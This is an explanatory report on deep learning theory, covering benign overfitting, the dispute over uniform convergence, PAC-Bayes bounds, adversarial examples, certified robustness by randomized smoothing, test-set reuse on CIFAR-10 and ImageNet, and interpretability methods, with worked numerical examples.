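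If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks simply count them. If a few dominate, both are smaller. The threshold

$$k^*=\min\{k\ge0:\ r_k\ge bn\}$$

is the number of strong directions to set aside before the rest look numerous and even compared with the $n$ examples. (Here $b$, like $c$ and $c_1$ below, is a constant greater than 1 that does not depend on $n$ or on the dimension.)

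If $k^*\ge n/c_1$, the expected excess error is at least $\sigma^2/c$, where $\sigma^2$ is a lower bound on the noise variance, so overfitting does real harm. Otherwise, the result depends on the noise term

$$V=\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal E\le c\,\|\theta^*\|^2\lambda_1\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{r_0}{n}},\frac{r_0}{n},\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right\}+c\,\sigma_y^2\,V\log(1/\delta),$$

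where $\sigma_y^2$ limits how spread out the noise can be and $\log(1/\delta)<n/c$. There is a matching lower bound for the noise term,

$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal E\ge\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\,V.$$

The first part of the upper bound is the error from distorting the signal, which is small if $r_0$ is small compared with $n$. The second part is the error from fitting the noise, which is small only if there are few strong directions and very many weak ones. The upper and lower bounds on this second error match up to constants, so overparameterization is necessary here. A perfect fit of this kind can be close to optimal only if there are many more weak directions than examples.

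### Where the noise goes

Take $n=1{,}000$ examples, noise of variance 1, one direction with eigenvalue 1 and 100,000 with eigenvalue 0.0001. The eigenvalues sum to 11, so $r_0=11$ and $r_0/n=0.011$. Setting aside the strong direction leaves $r_1=R_1=100{,}000$, far more than $n$, so $k^*=1$. Ignoring constants, the noise term is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}+\frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000}=0.011.$$

Fitting all the noise in 1,000 labels raises the model's prediction error by only about 1% of the noise variance.

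The weak part of each input has squared length about $100{,}000\times0.0001=10$, but in so many dimensions the weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular. Their inner product is typically only about $\sqrt{100{,}000\times0.0001^2}\approx0.03$. The model can therefore fit the noise in each training label almost separately. Fitting one unit of noise adds a tenth of that example's weak part to the parameters, which changes the prediction for a new input by only about 0.003. A thousand such changes with random signs add up to about $\sqrt{1{,}000}\times0.003\approx0.1$, whose square is the 0.01 in the formula.

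If the whole signal lies along the strong direction, the fit recovers about $1{,}000/(1{,}000+10)$, or 99%, of the right coefficient. The weak directions act like a mild penalty on large coefficients, although the fit includes no explicit penalty.

Now replace the weak directions with 2,000 of eigenvalue 0.005. The total variance is the same and $r_0/n$ is still 0.011, but $R_1=2{,}000$ and $n/R_1=0.5$. The private directions overlap too much, and noise leaks into new predictions. This overfitting is not benign. (The exact formula for equal variances, applied to the weak directions alone, gives about 1.0 instead of 0.5, an idea of what "ignoring constants" can hide.)

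Data like the first example may be less contrived than they look. In an infinite-dimensional space with a fixed covariance, benign overfitting requires the eigenvalues to shrink at a very particular rate, such as $1/(k\ln^2(k+1))$ but not $1/k^2$. In a space of large but finite dimension, it is enough for the data to vary strongly in a few directions and by a small, even amount in many others. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the typical case.

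They also say that the theorem does not directly cover deep networks. The proof requires the features to be a linear transformation of independent components. A deep network's features don't meet this condition even in the kernel regime, where a wide network is nearly linear in its parameters. They call extending the result to deep networks an important open problem.

Bartlett and colleagues first presented the work at a National Academy of Sciences colloquium on the science of deep learning, so the theorem did not originate in the Berkeley summer program. The Simons Institute recorded a talk about it, and Class Central's outline of *Benign Overfitting in Linear Prediction* includes implications for deep learning and adversarial examples.

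### The dispute over uniform convergence

Uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers every model in a class at once, had failed for the class of all networks. After 2016, many theorists tried applying uniform convergence only to the models that training finds, such as those with small weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this might not work either.

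Their first evidence came from training five-layer networks on larger and larger sets of handwritten digits, using one example per step. As the number of training examples $n$ grew, test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but the guarantees they computed grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data thus cut the test error by more than 60% while making the guarantee nearly five times worse. The guarantees behaved better with larger batches, so this result alone does not rule out the approach.

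The theoretical argument is harder to rebut. In their linear example, each input has a signal part, which determines the label $y=\pm1$, and a noise part in $D$ dimensions with squared length of about 32. One pass of gradient descent produces a classifier whose output is the sum of a signal term and a noise term. On a training example, the signal contributes 4 toward the right answer and the memorized noise contributes about 32. On a new example, the signal still contributes 4, but the noise contributes a random amount that is close to zero if $D$ is much larger than the number of training examples, $n$. At $D=1{,}000n$, its typical size is about 1. The classifier therefore generalizes well.

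Reversing the sign of every noise part in the training set changes the classifier's output to $4-32=-28$ in the direction of the right answer, so it gets every example wrong. The reversed data set was exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform guarantee may ignore a small fraction of data sets, but it must ignore the same ones for every model, so some original and its reversal both remain. The model trained on that original has test error near 0 but error 1 on the reversal. Therefore, even when the class contains only models that training produces, all with test error below $\epsilon$, the guarantee can be no better than $1-\epsilon$.

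Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons that learned to separate two nested spheres. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label, and the network misclassified essentially all of the moved points, even though its test error was low. They established that good generalization can coexist with a useless uniform guarantee, and they conjecture that this happens in practical deep networks. Their result concerns two-sided guarantees, which limit the gap between training and true error in both directions, and it does not rule out useful guarantees when training includes explicit regularization.

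Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted the negative result and even proved a version of it for minimum-norm regression. Their reply was to apply uniform convergence to a different model. Let $\hat\theta_0$ be the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Then

$$L(\hat\theta)-\hat L(\hat\theta)=[\hat L(\hat\theta_0)-\hat L(\hat\theta)]+[L(\hat\theta)-L(\hat\theta_0)]+[L(\hat\theta_0)-\hat L(\hat\theta_0)].$$

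The first bracket is approximately $\sigma^2$, because the real model fits the noise and the surrogate does not. The second is the harm done by fitting noise, which is about 0.011 in the first worked example. Only the third needs uniform convergence, which works for that bracket. Nobody could train this surrogate in practice, because that requires knowing the noise, but it is valid to use in a proof.

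In an early version of the paper, Negrea and colleagues claimed to need slightly weaker conditions than Bartlett and colleagues. Alexander Tsigler, one of Bartlett's coauthors, pointed out an error, and Negrea and colleagues now assume the same conditions and get essentially the same bound. Their contribution is therefore a different interpretation of the benign overfitting theorem, based partly on uniform convergence, rather than new cases of benign overfitting in regression. They also describe a more general way to build a surrogate, by averaging over models retrained after redrawing part of the data.

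A more direct defense came in 2021. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, asked for a guarantee only over models that fit the training data perfectly and have norm at most $B$. For Gaussian data they proved that, with high probability, all such models satisfy approximately

$$L(\theta)\le\frac{B^2\,T}{n},$$

where $T$ is the total variance of the weak directions. They also showed that the minimum-norm fit has norm of at most about $\|\theta^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/T}$. Substituting this for $B$ gives

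$$L(\hat\theta)\lesssim\left(\sigma+\|\theta^*\|\sqrt{T/n}\right)^2.$$

In the first worked example, $T=10$. With $\sigma=\|\theta^*\|=1$ and small correction factors left out, the error bound is $(1+0.1)^2=1.21$, while even a perfect rule would have an error of 1. As $T/n$ shrinks, the bound approaches this optimum, which recovers benign overfitting.

This is compatible with Nagarajan and Kolter's result. Their reversed data set is a problem because a model with low true error gets all of it wrong, but Koehler and colleagues exclude any model that does not fit the data at hand. The 2021 result also explains more than the surrogate argument, because it applies to every perfect fit with a low enough norm and so shows that low norm is a reason for good prediction. But it covers only linear regression, and its proof relies on Gaussian inputs.

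### PAC-Bayes bounds

A different approach tries to put an actual number on the error of a trained network. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomized model, which draws its parameters from a distribution $Q$ each time it makes a prediction. Before seeing the data, one fixes another distribution $P$, the prior. In one common form, the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ for every $Q$:

$$L(Q)\le\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

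where errors lie between 0 and 1 and KL measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. If both are Gaussian clouds of width $s$ with centers a distance $d$ apart, then $\mathrm{KL}=d^2/(2s^2)$. For $n=60{,}000$, $d=10$, $s=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is about 0.20. If the network tolerates twice as much random variation in its parameters, it falls to about 0.10. This is why flat minima matter: where the training error is flat, $s$ can be large without doing damage.

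In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this method to compute error bounds for a large randomized network on handwritten digits. MIT CSAIL's *Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks via PAC-Bayes* describes them as the first nonvacuous bounds in this setting. A bound is nonvacuous if it is below 100% error. This is a low standard, but earlier bounds for networks with millions of parameters had usually failed to meet it.

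A Simons Institute talk, apparently at the July 2019 workshop, also covered this approach. Dziugaite probably gave it, since the outline in Class Central's *What might generalization theory offer deep learning?* closely matches that of Dziugaite's *PAC-Bayesian Approaches to Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. One item in the outline, "Use SGD to predict SGD", seems to mean using some of the data to choose the prior, so that the final network ends up closer to it and KL is smaller. The main limitation is that the bound covers the randomized network, not the ordinary one that people use. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that in their examples, PAC-Bayes bounds for the original classifier are nearly vacuous too.

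### Other norms and distributions

By November 2026, theorists could derive the double descent curve rigorously in linear regression, random-feature models and kernel methods, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still calls a complete theory elusive. One gap is that the linear results mostly concern the Euclidean norm, which gradient descent favors. Many practitioners now train with other methods, such as Adam and Muon, which can favor other norms. In various settings, Adam finds the solution whose largest coefficient is as small as possible.

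Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, studied fits that minimize $\left(\sum_i|\theta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. Here $p=2$ is the Euclidean norm, and $p=\infty$ stands for the largest absolute coefficient. They require independent inputs whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, but not Gaussian inputs. Suppose a few strong directions carry the signal and $N$ weak ones have variance $s^2$. For $p\ge2$, overfitting is benign if

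$$s^2N^{2/q}\ll n\ll N,\qquad\text{where } \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The worked example, with $n=1{,}000$, $N=100{,}000$ and $s^2=0.0001$, easily meets the condition for the Euclidean norm, where the left side is 10. For $p=\infty$ the left side is a million, and the condition fails badly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails here because tiny coefficients on 100,000 weak directions barely affect the largest coefficient, so the fit may use those directions for the signal as well as the noise. Whether overfitting is benign therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

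For $p$ between 1 and 2, the number of weak directions has to be much larger, and the guarantee fails at $p=1$, where the norm is the sum of absolute values, as in the rich limit. Earlier work had shown that fitting noise under this norm can be benign when the inputs are Gaussian. Barzilai and Shamir constructed a case with the same covariance but inputs that take only two values, $\pm1$ for the strong direction and $\pm s$ for the rest. With probability at least 1/5, the excess error is at least $\sigma^2(\log n)/9$, which grows with more data. Here the fit effectively minimizes the largest training residual on the strong direction instead of the average squared residual, so a single very noisy label can distort it.

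The construction needs more than $2n2^n$ inputs per example, or over $10^{32}$ for 100 examples, so it won't arise in practice. But Barzilai and Shamir also fit 75 noisy points on a cosine curve using 2,000 features, and again the fit whose coefficients had the smallest sum of absolute values predicted clearly worse than the other two they tried, $p=2$ and $p=\infty$.

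## What did participants ask about robustness, new data and interpretation?

The theory of interpolation assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. Many of the July talks were about what happens when this assumption fails, because someone has tampered with the inputs or because the source has shifted a little.

### Adversarial examples

The Simons Institute's *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, a later public panel with Bubeck, mentions one adversarial example, a slightly altered picture of a panda that a network takes for a gibbon. Finding such an input is a lot like training in reverse. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the input that makes the error as large as possible:

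$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta;\theta),y).$$

Suppose a model classifies an image by the sign of a weighted sum of its 10,000 pixels, where each weight is +1 or −1. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction changes the sum by 100. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so the sum typically changes by only about 1. A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still be easy to attack.

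### Fragile features

In his July talk, *A New Perspective on Adversarial Perturbations*, Aleksander Madry of MIT argued that these failures come from real patterns in the data. Many researchers had regarded them as accidents of high dimension or limited data. The talk's outline matches *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar, Madry and colleagues. That paper came out in May, and the abstract of an ICLR workshop talk with the same title as Madry's July talk makes the same case, so the work began before the July workshop.

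In the paper, a feature is any function $g$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y=\pm1$, it is useful if $\mathbb E[y\,g(x)]$ is positive, and robust if

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,g(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is positive too, where $\delta$ ranges over the changes an attacker may make. Say the shape of an animal's ears has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and an attacker can lower that by 0.1. This feature is robust. A faint texture with a correlation of 0.6 that an attacker can lower by 1.5 is useful but fragile. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both.

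Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use fragile features. They changed each training image slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different target class, then relabeled the image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on the original, correctly labeled test images.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
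|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Images changed toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Images changed toward a class fixed by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will classify real dogs as cats and fail the test. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR10, so a network that scores 43.7% must have learned much from changes that people can hardly see. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, because the changes can also carry a little robust information. Gabriel Goh found that this robust information alone produces a little test accuracy.

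Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse. They took a network that had gone through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data during training, and built images that keep mainly the features this network uses. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network. Fragile features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because both have learned the same features from similar data.

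The paper acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete. Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit fragile features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the fragile features are, because researchers had extracted them from networks trained on labeled data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Both kinds seem to exist, but the first is enough to support the practical warning from 2019 that networks will remain vulnerable while useful fragile features exist, unless training discourages their use.

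### Randomized smoothing

Two July speakers presented randomized smoothing, a defense against adversarial examples with provable guarantees. Zico Kolter's talk, *Provable Robustness Beyond Bound Propagation*, covered the method from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Jerry Li's talk, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, covered an improvement he had worked on with colleagues at Microsoft.

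The method works with any classifier. Make many copies of the input, add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, classify them all and take the majority answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the input with Euclidean length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

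can alter the majority answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the safe radius is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. With two classes, its boundary turns out to be flat and perpendicular to the attacker's change $\delta$. Even then, the top class keeps a probability of

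$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers this from 90% to about 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

The ImageNet results are as follows. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose label is guaranteed not to change within the given radius.

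| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 can turn one black pixel white, or shift 1,000 pixels by about 3% each. Larger radii require more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

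Another limitation is that nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so one has to estimate it from samples. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, one can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. At $\sigma=0.5$, that limits the radius to about 1.23, however good the classifier is. The guarantee also covers only changes that are small in Euclidean distance, so it may not cover a slight rotation of a photo, which can change many pixels a lot.

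Salman, Yang and colleagues, including Li and Bubeck, kept the same guarantee in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) but trained a better underlying classifier. At each step they looked for the change to an image that most hurt the average prediction over noisy copies, then trained on noisy copies of the changed image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. Attacking the underlying classifier without the noise, as in standard adversarial training, worked noticeably less well.

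### Testing defenses that have no proof

Most defenses have no such guarantee, and researchers test them by attacking them. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because a better attack may succeed. For instance, a defense can make the error surface so irregular that an attacker who follows its slope misses adversarial examples that are still nearby. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, February 2019) says that other researchers quickly show most proposed defenses to be incorrect.

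The outline of the Simons Institute's July talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, includes a case study that sorts defenses from the 2018 ICLR conference into broken and correct ones. The speaker was probably Nicholas Carlini of Google, since he gave a talk of the same name at a security conference in August (Carlini, 2019). One recommendation was to begin with a threat model, a formal statement of when a system is supposed to be secure.

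Defenses did not get much better right away. In *Deep Learning: (still) Not Robust*, a 2021 talk, Carlini reported that he and three colleagues had evaluated 13 defenses from leading conferences between 2018 and 2020 and broken all of them. In other slides, Carlini (2021) listed two ideas that had survived, adversarial training and certified defenses such as smoothing. Such failures are still a concern, so *Evasion Attacks* (October 2026), a deliberately small study, uses more than one attack and treats simple preprocessing defenses as partial protection at best.

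### New test sets for old benchmarks

Benjamin Recht's talk, "Training on the Test Set and Other Heresies", was about the reuse of test sets. Researchers are supposed to use a test set only to check a finished model, but for about a decade they had been choosing models by their scores on the same few test sets. The scores might therefore have improved while the models did not. The talk probably drew on two papers that Recht wrote with Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar. For the first, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and found that the accuracy of many deep networks fell by 4 to 10 percentage points.

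The second, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, covers both benchmarks. For CIFAR10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original came from, and two of the researchers did the labeling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr, dating from about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to pick those that showed the right object. They followed the original instructions closely.

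Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Random sampling accounts for only about one point in either direction. The main remaining explanations are years of tuning to the old test images and a difference between the old images and the new ones.

This is where the ranking of the models matters. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most opportunity to tune. In fact, the ranking hardly changed, and better models usually lost less. On CIFAR10 the relationship was roughly

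$$\text{new accuracy}=1.69\times\text{old accuracy}-72.7,$$

in percentage points. A model that scored 90% on the old test scored about 79% on the new one, and a model that scored 95% scored about 88%. Progress on the old test set was real progress. (Tuning could still have cost every model the same amount, which this comparison cannot rule out.)

Slightly harder images would produce the same pattern. In a toy model from the paper, each classifier has a skill $s$ and classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If all images have difficulty 0, classifiers with skills 1 and 2 score 84% and 98%. If the difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 69% and 93%. The order is the same, but the weaker classifier loses far more accuracy.

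Recht and colleagues varied the difficulty directly on ImageNet. They recorded the share of workers who selected each image and built three test sets with different average shares. The average in the original set was 0.71.

| Average share of workers who selected the image | Average change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 |
| 0.85 | −3.2 |
| 0.93 | +2.1 |

The first set was supposed to match the original, so its large drop was a puzzle. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the drop to a statistical bias. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the measured share who selected it is noisy. An image that seven of ten workers selected may appeal to only 60% of all workers. If the pool contains many mediocre images, more of them will be overrated than good ones underrated, and the resulting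 test set will be harder than it appears. After correcting for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5.

Adversarial training did not help here. Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on the new CIFAR10 images, and it fell almost exactly on the same line as the others. One network is weak evidence, but the result suggests that robustness to adversarial attacks is different from robustness to ordinary new data.

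Both concerns have persisted beyond the original benchmarks. Raghunathan said in a later talk at the institute that deep networks often fail "catastrophically" when the test data differ systematically from the training data. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt addressed test scores in "Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence", presented at ICLR in 2025. Developers can train a model for the kind of question on a test without using the test itself, which makes scores hard to compare even when nobody has reused the test set.

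### Explaining what a network has learned

Fragile features also make networks harder to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that if a network relies on patterns people cannot see, no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to a person. The July workshop included Yu's talk on interpretation and another called "Interpretability – now what?". Been Kim probably gave the second talk. Class Central's outline of it, *Interpretability*, centers on a method that Kim describes in *Interpretability for Everyone* as her own approach for people outside machine learning.

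The method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a network that recognizes zebras uses stripes. She collects some striped images and some random ones, feeds them to the network and records the activity $a$ of one of its internal layers. A simple linear classifier then separates the two groups, and the direction $v$ that points toward the striped group represents the concept. For a zebra photo, the quantity

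$$\nabla_a h(a)\cdot v$$

measures how much the zebra score $h$ rises when the internal activity moves slightly toward "striped". If it is positive for most zebra photos, stripes probably matter to the network. Any set of images will give some direction, so one has to repeat the procedure with random sets to see whether the result is a fluke. The talk's outline includes an application to diabetic eye disease, where one can compare the network's concepts with those of doctors.

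The talk also covered sanity checks for more popular methods, such as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. One check is to replace the network's trained parameters with random numbers. If the map looks much the same afterward, it cannot be explaining what the network learned, however convincing it looks. The Institute for Advanced Study's abstract for a similar talk, *Interpretability for everyone*, also lists such checks.

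### Could language networks reason?

According to Class Central's outline, the August talk on whether language networks can reason covered early word-counting models, GPT-2's "cherry-picked" sample output, and the basic mistakes that good systems still made. It used Léon Bottou's 2011 definition of reasoning, roughly the ability to combine existing knowledge to answer a new question. The proposed direction for the 2020s was to build suitable structure into the network, as in the Neural State Machine, which turns a picture into a graph of objects and relations and answers questions by moving through the graph step by step.

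As of 2026, the answer to the talk's question is yes, although most of the progress came from language models that learn by predicting the next word. These models now reason far better than most people expected in 2019, generally without a separate graph of this kind. It is much less clear how they do this. In Mounk's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the internal mechanisms of such models, discusses how researchers can decode what a network represents and whether the "thinking" a model shows its users is how it reached its answer.
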